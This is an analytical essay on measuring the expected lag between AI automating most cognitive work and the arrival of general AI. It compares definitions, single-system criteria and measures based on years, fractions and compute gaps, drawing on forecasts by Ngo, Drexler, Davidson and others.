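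A forecaster can use task length to make the two events comparable. Lawyers and engineers often work on a case or a project for months, so it makes little sense to compare the automation of their whole jobs with a system that beats experts only at one-hour tasks. But the proposal requires only "most" tasks, fewer than the "nearly all" in Ngo's original claim.

### If general AI is already here

In a comment published in *Nature* in early 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current language models have general intelligence. According to Johnson's article for the University of California, they look for ability in several domains and strong performance within them. They don't require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no human has either.

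They sort the evidence into three tiers. The first covers basic literacy and adequate conversation, the second covers olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the third covers revolutionary scientific discoveries. They think the best models meet the first two tiers and that the third is too much to require, since very few people meet it.

Readers of *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, raised several objections to Chen and colleagues' argument. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues start from a standard of doing almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but then say that requiring tasks that involve a body reflects human-centred bias. If the standard is what humans can do, it isn't obvious why those tasks should be excluded. Will Conner suggested that general intelligence might require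 forming new goals in unfamiliar situations. Chen and colleagues had already answered this kind of worry by arguing that an oracle that only ever answered questions could still be intelligent.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by behaviour because, in principle, an enormous table listing the right answer to every question would answer well without any intelligence. This is a serious objection to a claim about intelligence, but it matters less for the lag, because a forecaster can define general AI by what a system does. Story's and Conner's objections matter more because they concern which abilities belong in the definition, and so could change the date when general AI counts as having arrived.

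Todd reached the opposite conclusion at about the same time. He compared AI with four prominent definitions and found that it met none. The systems he described were worse than almost everyone at managing a project for more than a couple of days, learning from experience over long periods and dealing with people trying to cheat them. Models have improved a great deal since then. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both said that general AI had arrived. But as the AGI Society points out, neither gave a definition or a test, and Legg called such declarations premature.

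If Chen and colleagues are right, general AI arrived no later than early 2026. If most cognitive work then becomes automatable in early 2029, the lag will be minus three years or lower. This would contradict the order in Ngo's sentence but would be only weak evidence against Drexler's model, because a language model that answers when asked is closer to one of Drexler's services than to an agent with its own long-term goals. The lag would be negative mostly because the standard for general AI is an individual human, who has general intelligence but can't do most jobs either.

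### One system or many

Ngo's definition also requires a single system. Without this condition, Drexler's complete collection of services counts as general AI even if every service in it is narrow. Davidson's end event doesn't require a single system. It occurs when AI could readily perform all cognitive tasks, which many narrow systems might do together.

The effect of the condition is easy to write down. Let *U* be the share of cognitive tasks that at least one AI system can do, and let *B* be the share that the best single system can do. The start event comes when *U* passes 50%. If "nearly all" means 95%, the collection becomes general when *U* reaches 95%, and a single system becomes general when *B* does. The lag for a single system is therefore

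(time for *U* to rise from 50% to 95%) + (time from *U* = 95% to *B* = 95%)

The second part can't be negative, because any task the best system can do is also a task that some system can do. If *U* passes 50% in 2029 and 95% in 2032, and *B* reaches 95% in 2037, the lag is three years for the collection and eight for the single system. The first three years depend on how hard the remaining tasks are, and the other five on how hard it is to put all the abilities into one system. Much of the disagreement between Drexler and his critics is about this second part.

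Since 2019, the way companies build AI has changed what to expect from both parts. Companies now adapt one broadly trained model, known as a foundation model, to many kinds of work, which costs much less than training a new model for each. Drexler's report could easily leave the impression that developers would train those separate models, starting with the cheapest, so that *U* would rise slowly while *B* stayed low.

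To see why this matters, suppose there are 100 kinds of cognitive work, and a separate model for each costs $10 billion. Alternatively, a company can spend $900 billion on a foundation model and then $1 billion adapting it to each kind of work. Both routes cost $1 trillion in total.

| Total spending | Kinds of work covered by separate models | Kinds of work covered by a shared model |
|---|---|---|
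| $500 billion | 50 | 0 |
| $900 billion | 90 | 0 |
| $950 billion | 95 | 50 |
| $995 billion | 99 | 95 |
| $1 trillion | 100 | 100 |

Going from 50 kinds of work to 95 costs $450 billion with separate models but $45 billion with a shared one. The second part of the lag also shrinks if one version of the model can keep all the adaptations, because *B* then rises with *U*. Real progress is less sudden than in the table because foundation models are useful for many tasks long before they can do nearly everything, and each generation tends to be more general than the last.

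Specialised services may still survive. A very general model costs more to run than a small one, so a company that sells translation has a reason to compress its model and keep only what translation needs. An AI that runs a company, however, might need to be as general as possible. The economy could end up with thousands of specialised services derived from a handful of foundation models. These services would resemble Drexler's collection in what they do, even though the way companies made them would make them look like variants of one system.

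Even identical copies of a model are hard to count. Millions can run at once with the same training and built-in knowledge, which is a reason to count them as one system. But each usually handles its own request and has no information about what the others are doing, so they don't act together as the parts of a person's brain do. Ownership doesn't help decide whether they are one system, since one company could own a thousand unrelated programs.

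### Three hard cases

The first case is one model with many tools, such as a search engine, a calculator and a program that runs code. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools. They argue that companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together, and that people learn little about the product they will use from tests of the model alone. They acknowledge that this approach has a drawback, because it makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

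Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of tools because they think tools can make a model seem more general than it is. A search engine, for example, can make up for a model's unreliable memory without giving it the ability to build up experience. Burnell and colleagues' approach is more useful for measuring the lag, because a client doesn't care whether a lawyer remembered a case or looked it up. Tasks long enough to require learning on the job will expose the gap in memory anyway.

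The software around a model can greatly change its score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with standard software, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. A forecaster asking whether "GPT-6 Astra" had passed a 95% threshold would have to specify which set-up the name refers to. Todd argues that a model doesn't count as general AI just because somebody could add the right software later, since the general system doesn't exist until someone builds it.

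Whether a model with tools counts as general AI also depends on how much of the work the tools do. If they include a legal AI, a medical AI and an accounting AI, the model that calls them may do little more than pass on messages. With enough tools like these, the single model with tools becomes the same thing as Drexler's whole collection.

If 50 copies of a model complete a software project in a week, and one copy could have done it alone in a year, the team adds speed but no new abilities. It therefore makes sense to count the model as one system that can do the project. But if a single copy would lose track after a few days, and the team succeeds only because the copies share notes and check each other's work, the ability belongs to the team and its notes. The forecaster should then include both in the system being tested.

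Teams of different models need more care. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that an internal model had produced a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, and that it had then used GPT-6 Astra to formalise and verify the result. The AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with abilities that belong to several systems. OpenAI could count the two models as one system, but it would then have to put them through all the other tests as a unit.

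The third case is a router, a program that reads each request and sends it to a specialised model. The user sees one product, and a router with enough specialised models could pass a long list of separate tasks. Counting the models doesn't show whether the whole is a single system, and Burnell and colleagues note that the human brain also has modules with different functions.

Tasks that cross specialities are a better test of whether an AI is general. Suppose a company wants to buy a hospital and needs advice that combines medicine, tax and employment law. Three specialists might each write a good memo without noticing that the tax-saving plan would leave the emergency department short of doctors. If an AI product handles such requests badly, it is a collection of specialist systems that share an interface.

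### What a test of singleness has to specify

A usable criterion would be that an AI counts as a single system if one fixed version can do nearly all the tasks on the list, including mixed and unfamiliar ones, without anyone choosing, adding or retraining parts along the way. A forecaster has to settle five things before applying this criterion.

1. **The boundary.** The tester lists every model, tool, memory store and piece of coordinating software that belongs to the system. Human experts in the comparison get the same ordinary tools, such as search engines and calculators.
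2. **The version.** The same set-up takes every test. The system may learn as it works, but engineers may not swap in a new specialist when it fails.
3. **Mixed and new tasks.** The list includes work that combines several fields, as well as tasks that nobody designed a component for.
4. **Carrying knowledge over.** If the system learns a client's spending limit while doing the accounts, it should respect that limit when it negotiates a contract next week.
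5. **The common standard.** Quality, price and access follow the same rules for the end event as for the start event.

The share of mixed tasks on the list can determine whether a product counts as general AI. Suppose a router's specialists succeed at 97% of tasks in their own fields, but the product succeeds at only 40% of mixed tasks. If mixed tasks make up 1% of the list, the overall success rate is 96.4% and the product passes a 95% threshold, but if they make up 20%, the rate falls to 85.6% and it fails. The forecaster should take the share from a study of what people do at work, since otherwise anyone can change the date of general AI by rewriting the list.

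By this criterion, a model with tools counts as one system if the tools stay fixed, and so does a team of copies with a shared memory. A router may also count if its specialists can combine their knowledge. Drexler's complete collection would count if its coordinating service were good enough, even if it consisted of thousands of separate models.

Some readers will find that last result unacceptable because they worry about an agent that pursues its own long-term goals. The number of parts in a system is a poor guide to that danger, since a network of specialists might pursue a goal together and a single general model might do only what people ask. A study of how long people will have before such an agent exists should use the agent's arrival as the end event and test directly for such goals.

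## Measuring the lag in years or as a share of the time to general AI

Ngo expressed the lag as a fraction, claiming that more than 75% of the jobs on his list would pass within the first 75% of the wait for general AI. A commenter in the 2019 thread asked why he hadn't used years. The commenter argued that if the wait was two years and most jobs became automatable within a year and a half, the lag would be much less striking and important than "significantly before" suggested. Ngo replied that a figure in years would reflect people's timelines (their forecasts of when general AI will arrive) more than Drexler's model.

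The commenter had counted the two years from the arrival of comprehensive services, but Ngo clarified that he was counting from the day he wrote. The objection still holds, because a lag of six months is short whenever the two years begin.

Ngo also had a point, because the lag a forecaster predicts in years depends partly on when they expect general AI. In 2019, someone who expected it in 2200 could predict a lag of 30 years without believing anything unusual about AI services, while someone who expected it in 2025 could, unless most jobs could already be automated, predict six years at most, however much they agreed with Drexler.

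### What the 75% commits a forecaster to

Let *t*₀ be the reference date, *A* the date when most of the jobs become automatable, and *T* the date when general AI arrives. Ngo's claim is then

(*A* − *t*₀) / (*T* − *t*₀) ≤ 0.75

If the wait for automation takes up at most three quarters of the whole wait, the lag takes up at least the remaining quarter:

*T* − *A* ≥ 0.25 × (*T* − *t*₀)

The fractional lag is the lag divided by the total time to general AI, so the claim requires a fractional lag of at least 25%. Counting that time from the start of 2019 gives the following minimum lags.

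| General AI arrives at the start of | Whole wait | Latest date for most jobs to become automatable | Minimum lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 10 years | mid-2026 | 2.5 years |
| 2039 | 20 years | start of 2034 | 5 years |
| 2059 | 40 years | start of 2049 | 10 years |

Equivalently, the claim is that the lag will last at least a third as long as the wait for automation. If AI automates the jobs in mid-2026, seven and a half years after the reference date, the lag must last at least two and a half years. If general AI hasn't arrived by the start of 2029, people could declare Ngo right then, without knowing when or whether it will.

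Nobody could declare him wrong that early, because even if no job on the list had passed by 2029, they might all pass in 2040 and general AI might arrive in 2060. The thread had asked for predictions about the next ten years at most, and neither the fraction nor a lag in years provides one without a date for one of the two events.

The required lag also depends heavily on the percentage Ngo chose. If automation happens in mid-2026, his 75% requires a lag of two and a half years. Choosing 50% would require seven and a half years, and choosing 90% would require only ten months.

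### Whether the lag grows with the wait

Measuring the lag as a fraction of the time to general AI removes the effect of timelines only if the lag grows in proportion to that time. Suppose two forecasters both accept Drexler's model but disagree about how hard AI is to develop. One expects general AI in 10 years and the other in 40, because she thinks every stage will take four times as long. Their lags might be 3 years and 12 years, both 30% of the time to general AI, so they agree about Ngo's claim despite their different timelines.

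Now suppose they both think the lag will last two years, whenever general AI arrives. They might expect a company whose AI can do most jobs to need one more generation of data centres to make it general, which would take about two years to build. The fractional lag is then 2/(*T* − *t*₀), which reaches 25% only if general AI arrives within eight years of the reference date. It is 20% if general AI takes 10 years and 5% if it takes 40. A forecaster who expected general AI within six years would say that Ngo was right, and one who expected it in 40 would say that he was wrong, even though they agreed about the lag in years. In this case Ngo's fraction brings back the dependence on timelines that he wanted to remove, and a figure in years would avoid it.

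The truth could easily lie between these cases. If the lag is one year plus 15% of the whole wait for general AI, it grows with the wait but not in proportion. Ngo's claim then holds for waits of up to ten years and fails for longer ones, and the lag depends on timelines whether it is measured in years or as a share of the wait.

Two models give some support to the idea that longer waits for general AI come with longer lags. In Davidson's *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), the easier general AI is to develop, the less time passes between AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily perform all of them. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), early arrival also tends to come with fast progress near the end. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, isn't sure this is correct. He suspects that if AI takes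 a long time to reach the relevant thresholds, the last stretch could be extremely fast, because vast amounts of computing power will have accumulated by then and the first methods to succeed will use it inefficiently.

Neither model measures this lag directly. Davidson's interval starts at 20% of tasks, well before "most". The AI Futures Project's interval starts with an Automated Coder. A leading AI company with this AI would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The interval ends with AI that is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

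Davidson's model also contains an effect that works against proportionality. When he held the difficulty of general AI fixed and changed only the length of the interval, shortening it by two years delayed general AI by three years. This is because AI becomes useful later when the interval is shorter, so it has less time to speed up AI research before general AI arrives.

For example, suppose general AI would take 20 years and the interval would fill the last six, or 30% of the total. If the interval shrinks to four years and general AI takes 23, the fraction falls to 17%. Under the proportional assumption, the interval would have grown to 6.9 years.

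In Davidson's model, if two forecasters disagree about how hard general AI is to build, the one who expects it later should usually expect a longer lag. If they agree about the difficulty but disagree about how early AI becomes useful, the one who expects general AI later should expect a shorter lag.

Readers of a LessWrong post on this subject, *For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off*, questioned whether fixing the difficulty is enough to settle the matter. The post argues that, for a given difficulty, general AI arrives sooner if AI improves gradually than if it improves suddenly, because the useful systems that come first attract money and speed up research. One reader replied that this depends on which date the two histories have in common at the start, and gave two examples. With 20 years as the common date, they work out as follows:

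- **Same date for general AI.** General AI would take 20 years in both histories. In the gradual one, useful systems appear early and speed up the work, which might bring general AI forward to year 10. Gradual progress makes it arrive sooner.
- **Same date for AI that is half as difficult.** This weaker AI would take 20 years in both histories. In the sudden one, general AI arrives at the same moment, but in the gradual one it would take until year 30. Help from early systems might bring the weaker AI forward to year 10 and general AI to year 25. Gradual progress still makes general AI arrive five years later than in the sudden history.

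The reader made up these numbers to show the logic, so they can't tell us which starting assumption is better. But they illustrate that even if useful AI speeds up research, a longer lag could go with either an earlier or a later general AI. Anyone who uses the fraction because they think it is independent of timelines has to argue for that separately.

A forecaster can check whether a fraction suits her views by estimating the lag for two different arrival dates. Suppose she expects a lag of three years if general AI arrives at the start of 2031. Those three years are 25% of the 12 years since the start of 2019. If she thinks the lag will be a fixed share of the wait, she should expect six years if general AI arrives at the start of 2043. If she still expects three years, she should state her forecast in years.

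### Where the count begins

The fraction also depends on the reference date, which has no effect on the lag in years. Suppose most cognitive work becomes automatable in mid-2026 and general AI arrives at the start of 2029. The lag is two and a half years, but its share of the wait for general AI varies widely with the date on which the wait is taken to begin.

| Count from the start of | Whole wait | Fractional lag |
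|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 73 years | 3.4% |
| 2000 | 29 years | 8.6% |
| 2019 | 10 years | 25% |
| 2025 | 4 years | 62.5% |

Ngo's claim is barely true when measured from 2019 and easily true from 2025. If he had made it at the start of 2018, it would have been false for the same history, with a fractional lag of 23%. If the count begins after the start event, the fraction exceeds 100%, because the lag is longer than the time remaining until general AI.

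The two oldest dates in the table come from Davidson (2021), *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a forecast that required a similar choice. Davidson estimated the chance of general AI partly from how long people had tried to build it without success, so he had to choose a start date for those attempts. He mostly used 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that is widely regarded as the beginning of AI research, but he also tested 2000. On one set of assumptions, the later date raised the probability of general AI by 2036 from 9% to 12%. When he counted researchers' years of work instead of calendar years, the later date raised the probability from 15% to 25%.

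Davidson looked for the start of serious research because failures before then are little evidence of how hard the problem is. The fractional lag has no natural starting point. The best starting point for a forecast is probably the day somebody makes it, as long as that date then stays fixed.

Because the claim counts time "from now", it becomes easier to satisfy when people repeat it in later years, even if the expected lag stays the same. Suppose that in January 2027 someone expects most cognitive work to become automatable in January 2029 and general AI to arrive in January 2031. Counting from January 2019, automation takes 10 of the 12 years, or 83%, so Ngo's claim fails. Counting from January 2027, it takes two of the four years, or 50%, so a claim with the same wording succeeds.

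Forecasters already use a different proportional measure to track AI progress. In a 2026 update, AI Futures Project compared real progress with *AI 2027*, a scenario it had published in April 2025, and concluded that AI was advancing roughly 70–90% as fast as the scenario had projected. It calculated that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace.

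At that pace, anything that takes 12 months in the scenario takes 16 months in reality. If this applied evenly to everything, every interval would grow by a third but keep its share of the total, which is the proportional-lag assumption. But the pace differs between the things the group tracks. AI's speed-up of AI research seems to be rising much more slowly, relative to the scenario, than the other measures. This is partly because the group has lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario, which it acknowledges makes "pace" a less natural way to describe the difference. A measure of relative progress can therefore change because someone revises the starting point, even when nothing changes in the present.

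### If general AI never arrives

If most jobs become automatable and general AI never arrives, the lag never ends, so it has no length in years. A claim that it will last at least three years still comes true three years after the start event. The fractional lag approaches 100%, because the time before the start event is a shrinking share of the total. Ngo's claim would be true in this case, though Drexler's critics might reasonably object that he was right only in a technical sense. If neither event ever happens, there is no lag to measure.

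Even a small chance that general AI never arrives affects how a forecaster can average her estimates of the lag. Davidson gave an initial weight of 10–20% to the possibility that general AI can't be built. If there is a 10% chance that the lag never ends, the mean lag in years is infinite, whatever happens in the other 90% of cases. The mean fractional lag is still finite. It is 32.5%, for example, if the fractional lag is 25% when general AI arrives and 100% when it doesn't. A forecaster can still measure the lag in years if she uses the median, which is finite as long as the chance that the lag never ends is below 50%.

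The mean and median of a forecast can be far apart. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus, asks how long the first superintelligent AI will take to follow a weak form of general AI. The median answer from 320 forecasters was about 30 months, but they put 12.1% of their probability on more than 600 months, which alone adds at least 73 months to the mean. The median would be the same whether that 12.1% meant 51 years, 500 years or never.

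Forecasters can also leave these cases out and say so. In his 2023 forecast, Davidson assumes that general AI arrives by 2100. On that condition, he estimates about a 50% chance that the stretch from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks takes less than three years, and about an 80% chance that it takes less than ten. Someone who thinks general AI may well arrive after 2100, or never, can't use these as overall probabilities for the stretch's length.

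### If general AI comes first

If general AI comes first, both measures become negative, but the fraction treats early and late arrivals very differently.

If the reference date is the start of 2027, most work becomes automatable at the start of 2028, and general AI arrives at the start of 2031, the lag is three years, or 75% of the four-year wait for general AI. If the two events swap dates, the lag is minus three years, or −300% of the one-year wait. A forecaster who considers these two scenarios equally likely has a mean lag of zero years and a mean fractional lag of −112.5%. The fraction can't rise above 100% when most work becomes automatable after the reference date, but it can fall without limit. Forecasters who think general AI may come first should therefore avoid averaging fractions.

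They also need a question that allows either event to come first. Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021) is about the gap between general AI and the first year in which the world economy is 25% larger than in any year before. Its range runs from −50 to +50 years, and forecasters can also put probability beyond either end. The median among 63 forecasters was about four years, but they gave a 25% chance to values below −1.9 years. A question that accepted only positive answers would have excluded that quarter of the forecast.

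The other Metaculus question doesn't allow negative answers, which is reasonable because a superintelligent AI would presumably also count as a weak general AI. But the two events that define the lag are guaranteed to happen in a fixed order only under some definitions, so a question about the lag should normally allow negative values.

### Pauses and other delays

If a government stopped companies from training more capable AI for several years, both measures would change for reasons unrelated to Drexler's model. The effect would depend on when the pause came. The table uses dates at the start of each year and counts from 2019.

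| | Most work automatable | General AI arrives | Lag | Fractional lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 2028 | 2030 | 2 years | 18% |
| Five-year pause before the start event | 2033 | 2035 | 2 years | 12.5% |
| Five-year pause after the start event | 2028 | 2035 | 7 years | 44% |

A pause before the start event reduces the fraction without changing the lag in years. If the pause comes after the start event, both increase, which makes Ngo's claim true in this example even though the technology is the same.

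Forecasters can forget to say whether they allow for non-technical slowdowns. AI Futures Project admits that it was unclear about this. Its supplementary materials implied that its forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, while some of its forecasters were assuming none. Since the 2026 update, its forecasts have been conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. That condition also suits a test of Drexler's model because it keeps politics out of the result, but someone planning for the real world needs a forecast that includes politics.

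### What each measure is good for

Years are better for planning, because passing laws and retraining workers take about the same time however long the whole wait is. If it takes two years to retrain an accountant, a lag of 25% is long enough only if the whole wait is at least eight years. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) makes the related point that which strategies make sense depends on how close general AI is. A fraction doesn't distinguish a short wait from a long one, since a 25% lag could be six months or ten years.

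Expressing the lag as a fraction of the time to general AI is better for comparing people with different timelines, provided they expect the lag to grow roughly in proportion to that time. For example, someone who expects general AI in 2035 and someone who expects it in 2060 may agree on what fraction of the wait will remain once AI can do most jobs. Otherwise, it is clearer to ask both of them how long the lag would be if general AI arrived in a particular year.

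A claim can also use both measures. A minimum in years answers the commenter's objection, because a fraction of 25% would no longer be enough when the whole wait is very short. The claim then needs a fixed reference date, a rule for what happens if general AI never arrives, and a condition about pauses. With these additions, Ngo's claim might read:

> At least eight of the ten jobs on the 2019 list will become automatable at least two years before general AI arrives, and within the first 75% of the time from 1 January 2019 to its arrival. If general AI has not arrived by 31 December 2100, it counts as arriving on that day. The claim is void if governments pause AI development for more than a year.

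The two-year minimum is the stricter requirement if general AI arrives within eight years of the reference date, and the 75% requirement is stricter after that. If eight jobs pass in mid-2026 and general AI arrives at the start of 2029, the claim is just barely true. If general AI arrives a month earlier, the claim is false, even though the lag is still well over two years.

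## Measuring the lag in computing power, research effort or economic growth

The lag in years depends on how much AI still has to improve once it can do most cognitive work, and on how fast it improves. A forecaster can separate the two by measuring the remaining distance in some other unit and then dividing by a speed:

lag in years = remaining distance / average speed

Suppose two forecasters both think that general AI takes 1,000 times as much computing power to train as AI that can do most cognitive work. One expects companies to increase their computing power tenfold every year, so she predicts a lag of three years. The other expects a tenfold increase every two years, so he predicts six. The difference comes from their views on chip production and investment rather than their views on AI.

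### Davidson's gap in computing power

Davidson set out this method in his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, and several later models borrow it. He assumed that developers could have trained general AI with the algorithms of 2020 if they had had enough computing power. Better algorithms then simply reduce the amount they need. If a 2025 algorithm gets as much out of one arithmetic operation as a 2020 algorithm got out of ten, a training run with the newer algorithm has ten times the effective compute. For the largest training run at any time,

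effective compute = efficiency of algorithms × operations per dollar × dollars spent

A company that doubles all three therefore has eight times as much effective compute.

The distance in Davidson's model is the extra effective compute it takes to train AI that could readily perform all cognitive tasks, compared with AI that could readily perform 20% of them. (AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations could profitably adapt to it within a year.) His best guess is 4 orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times as much, though he considers anything from about 1 to 8 plausible. The guess rests on rough comparisons that point in different directions:

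- OpenAI used about 300 times as much computing power to train GPT-3 as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap. Since 300 × 300 is 90,000, this suggests about 5 orders of magnitude.
- In people, a 10% larger brain goes with about five extra IQ points. If that pattern continued, a brain ten times larger would add about 120 points, which seems enough to cross the gap. A model ten times larger might take 100 times as much computing power to train, which suggests 2 orders of magnitude.
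- Developers might get to 20% by training AI on tasks that last seconds, but need tasks that last months to get to 100%. The gap would then exceed 5 orders of magnitude.
- If firms find it hard to hand over only part of a job, AI has to be nearly good enough to do everything before it can readily do 20%. This suggests a smaller gap.

Davidson's choice of 20% is also a judgement. He thought a few isolated successes, such as driverless cars, could account for 5%, and that at 50% AI might already have transformed the world. The lag covers only the later part of his interval.

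To turn the distance into years, he started with a toy model in which nobody uses AI to speed up research. Once investors realise how much AI is worth, each year companies roughly triple the share of the world's AI chips they devote to the largest training run. Effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year until that share reaches its limit, and then by about 0.4. The average is roughly 0.5, so 4 orders of magnitude take about eight years.

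His full model changes this figure twice, and a simulation that varies its assumptions changes it again.

| Version of the model | Time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Toy model without help from AI | 8 years |
| Full model with more bottlenecks, still without help from AI | about 12 years |
| Full model with help from AI | about 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 simulations | about 3 years (10th to 90th percentile: 0.8 to 12.5) |

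AI speeds up research by freeing people to concentrate on what AI can't do. When AI does half of all research tasks, the same researchers can do twice as much of the other half, so research output at least doubles. Davidson's best guess is that output could rise about eightfold if companies ran enough AIs on the automated half.

A small calculation in Davidson's footnotes gives about the same speedup from AI's help as the full simulation. Let *u* be the share of tasks that AI can't yet do. Without AI's help, suppose *u* falls at a constant speed of 1, so it reaches zero after a time of *u*. With AI's help, suppose the speed is 1/*u*, so that research goes twice as fast when half the tasks remain. The time is then *u*²/2. Starting from *u* = 0.8, when AI can do 20% of tasks, the two times are 0.8 and 0.32, so AI's help shortens the time by a factor of 2.5.

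The formula can also isolate the part of Davidson's interval that belongs to the lag. Starting from *u* = 0.5, the time with AI's help is 0.125, which is 39% of the 0.32 for the whole interval. If the whole interval takes five years, AI goes from half of all tasks to all of them in about two. Without AI's help, that step would take 7.5 of the 12 years. AI's help therefore shortens the lag by a larger proportion than it shortens the whole interval.

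The simulated median is below the best guess of five years for two reasons. First, the simulation excludes combinations of assumptions that can't occur together, such as a very large gap and general AI that needs little computing power, which lowers the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. Second, it allows for AI research being easier to automate than other work, so AI might already be doing much of that research by the time it can do 20% of tasks in the wider economy.

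### Why easier general AI means a faster crossing

The gap is likely to be smaller if general AI is easier to build, because the gap can't exceed the remaining distance to general AI. Davidson's median guess was that general AI needs 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms, and he doubted that 10²⁷ would be enough for 20% of tasks. On those estimates, the gap is less than 9 orders of magnitude. If general AI needed only 10³⁰ operations, the gap would be less than 3 orders of magnitude.

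Companies can also cross the gap faster if AI reaches 20% of tasks early. When Davidson wrote, he estimated that they could still increase the largest training run's share of the world's chips by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Much of that room would remain at that point, so a company could make its training runs ten times larger in about two years by taking over existing chips. If general AI is hard, companies will have used up this room before they reach 20% and will then have to wait for new factories, better chips and better algorithms.

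The two effects reinforce each other. In the toy model, halving the gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 2 cuts the time to cross it from eight years to two or three. When Davidson reran his simulation with general AI needing about 10³¹ operations instead of 10³⁶, the median time fell from 2.9 years to 1.7.

### GATE's gap fraction

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could change the world economy, expresses the gap as a fraction. Let *C*(*x*%) be the effective compute needed to automate *x*% of tasks, written as a power of ten, so that 10³⁰ operations counts as 30. Let *C*(initial) be the same figure for the largest training run at the start of the simulation. The gap fraction is

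(*C*(100%) − *C*(20%)) / (*C*(100%) − *C*(initial))

The model starts in 2025 with a largest training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is about 10²⁵·⁷. It assumes that full automation needs 10³⁶·⁵. The whole distance is therefore 10.8 orders of magnitude, and the default fraction of 0.55 makes the gap about 6 of them. (The paper also gives the default as 0.52 in one place, which would make the gap 5.6.)

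Epoch AI chose 0.55 because it thought AI might start to automate much more work after another decade of growth in computing power, which would add about 5 orders of magnitude at the pace of the time. It calls its evidence weak and lets users choose values between 0.4 and 0.8. A fraction of zero would mean AI can't automate any more work until it can automate all of it, while a fraction of one would mean automation starts rising at once.

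GATE counts all labour, including physical work, and its formula starts at 20%, so the gap fraction isn't quite the lag as a share of compute. But a forecaster can work out that share from the model's automation curve. The automated share of labour stays at 10% until training runs reach the threshold, then rises by the same amount with each order of magnitude of compute until it reaches 100%. It passes 50% after four ninths of the gap. The remaining 3.3 orders of magnitude, from 50% to 100%, are 31% of the whole distance.

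The gap fraction equals the fractional lag in time only if effective compute grows at a constant pace. Both divide what comes after the start event by the whole distance from a reference date. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year until AI can automate 20% of tasks, the first 4.9 orders of magnitude take 9.8 years. The next table shows what happens if the pace changes at that point.

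| Orders of magnitude per year after 20% | Years from 20% to 100% | Share of the total time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 23.6 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 11.8 | 55% |
| 1 | 5.9 | 38% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 23% |

In all four cases, 55% of the distance in computing power remains when AI reaches 20% of tasks. But Ngo's claim that the lag takes up at least a quarter of the time would be false in the last case, even if the lag started at 20% of tasks. A forecaster who expects AI to speed up research should expect the lag to take up a smaller fraction of the time than of the distance in computing power.

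The gap fraction also depends on its reference date. Once the largest training run is 100 times as large as at the start of 2025, the same gap of 5.9 orders of magnitude will be 67% of the remaining distance.

### What effective compute leaves out

The lag measured in effective compute doesn't change when investment does. A government pause could lengthen the lag in years but not in orders of magnitude. Measuring in effective compute also makes it easier to update a forecast. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected, and newer data bring his model's date for general AI forward from about 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s. His estimate of 4 orders of magnitude could still be right, but companies would achieve that increase in fewer years.

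The unit works only if more computing power and better algorithms can take today's kind of AI all the way to general AI. Neither Davidson's model nor *GATE* represents training data separately. If developers run short of good data about month-long projects, they could reach the forecast level of effective compute and still not have general AI. Progress might also come in jumps. Davidson adjusted his simulation by eye to allow for this and for practical delays, which widened his range from 0.8–12.5 years to 0.3–20 years.

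Measuring only training compute also leaves out the compute companies use to run AI. Davidson cites work by OpenAI in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best improved results as much as making the model 30 times larger. In GATE, companies can by default make up for 10 times less training compute by using 100 times more compute to run the AI, up to a limit of 100,000 times more. At that limit, they could automate a task that would otherwise need a training run about 300 times larger, if they were willing to pay for it. A forecaster who measures the gap in training compute should state how much compute is available to run the AI at each end of the gap.

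### Years of research without AI

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of the research behind the scenario *AI 2027*, measured the distance between AI milestones by how long people would take to make the same progress without AI. The first milestone is a superhuman coder, an AI that can do the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. The forecast estimated how many years each later milestone would take with the same researchers and supply of chips, then shortened these times by the amount that AI was expected to speed up research.

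| Next milestone | Human-only years | Speed-up from AI during the step | Median time in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that matches the best human AI researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 times | 0.3 years |
| AI vastly better than any human AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 times | 0.3 years |
| AI vastly better than the best people at every cognitive task | 95 | 250 to 2,000 times | 0.16 years |

The human-only years add up to 118, yet the forecast's median for the whole stretch is about one year. (The medians for the separate steps add up to less than that, because medians of uncertain times don't generally add.)

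A formula shows how the conversion works. Suppose a step takes *W* human-only years, and the speed-up rises exponentially from *a* at the start to *b* at the end as the research progresses. The step then takes

*W* × (1/*a* − 1/*b*) / ln(*b*/*a*)

calendar years. For the second and third steps this gives 0.30 and 0.16 years, the same as the simulation. It gives 0.40 years for the first step, where the simulated median is lower partly because Kokotajlo and Lifland allow a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder can already do the whole of a researcher's job.

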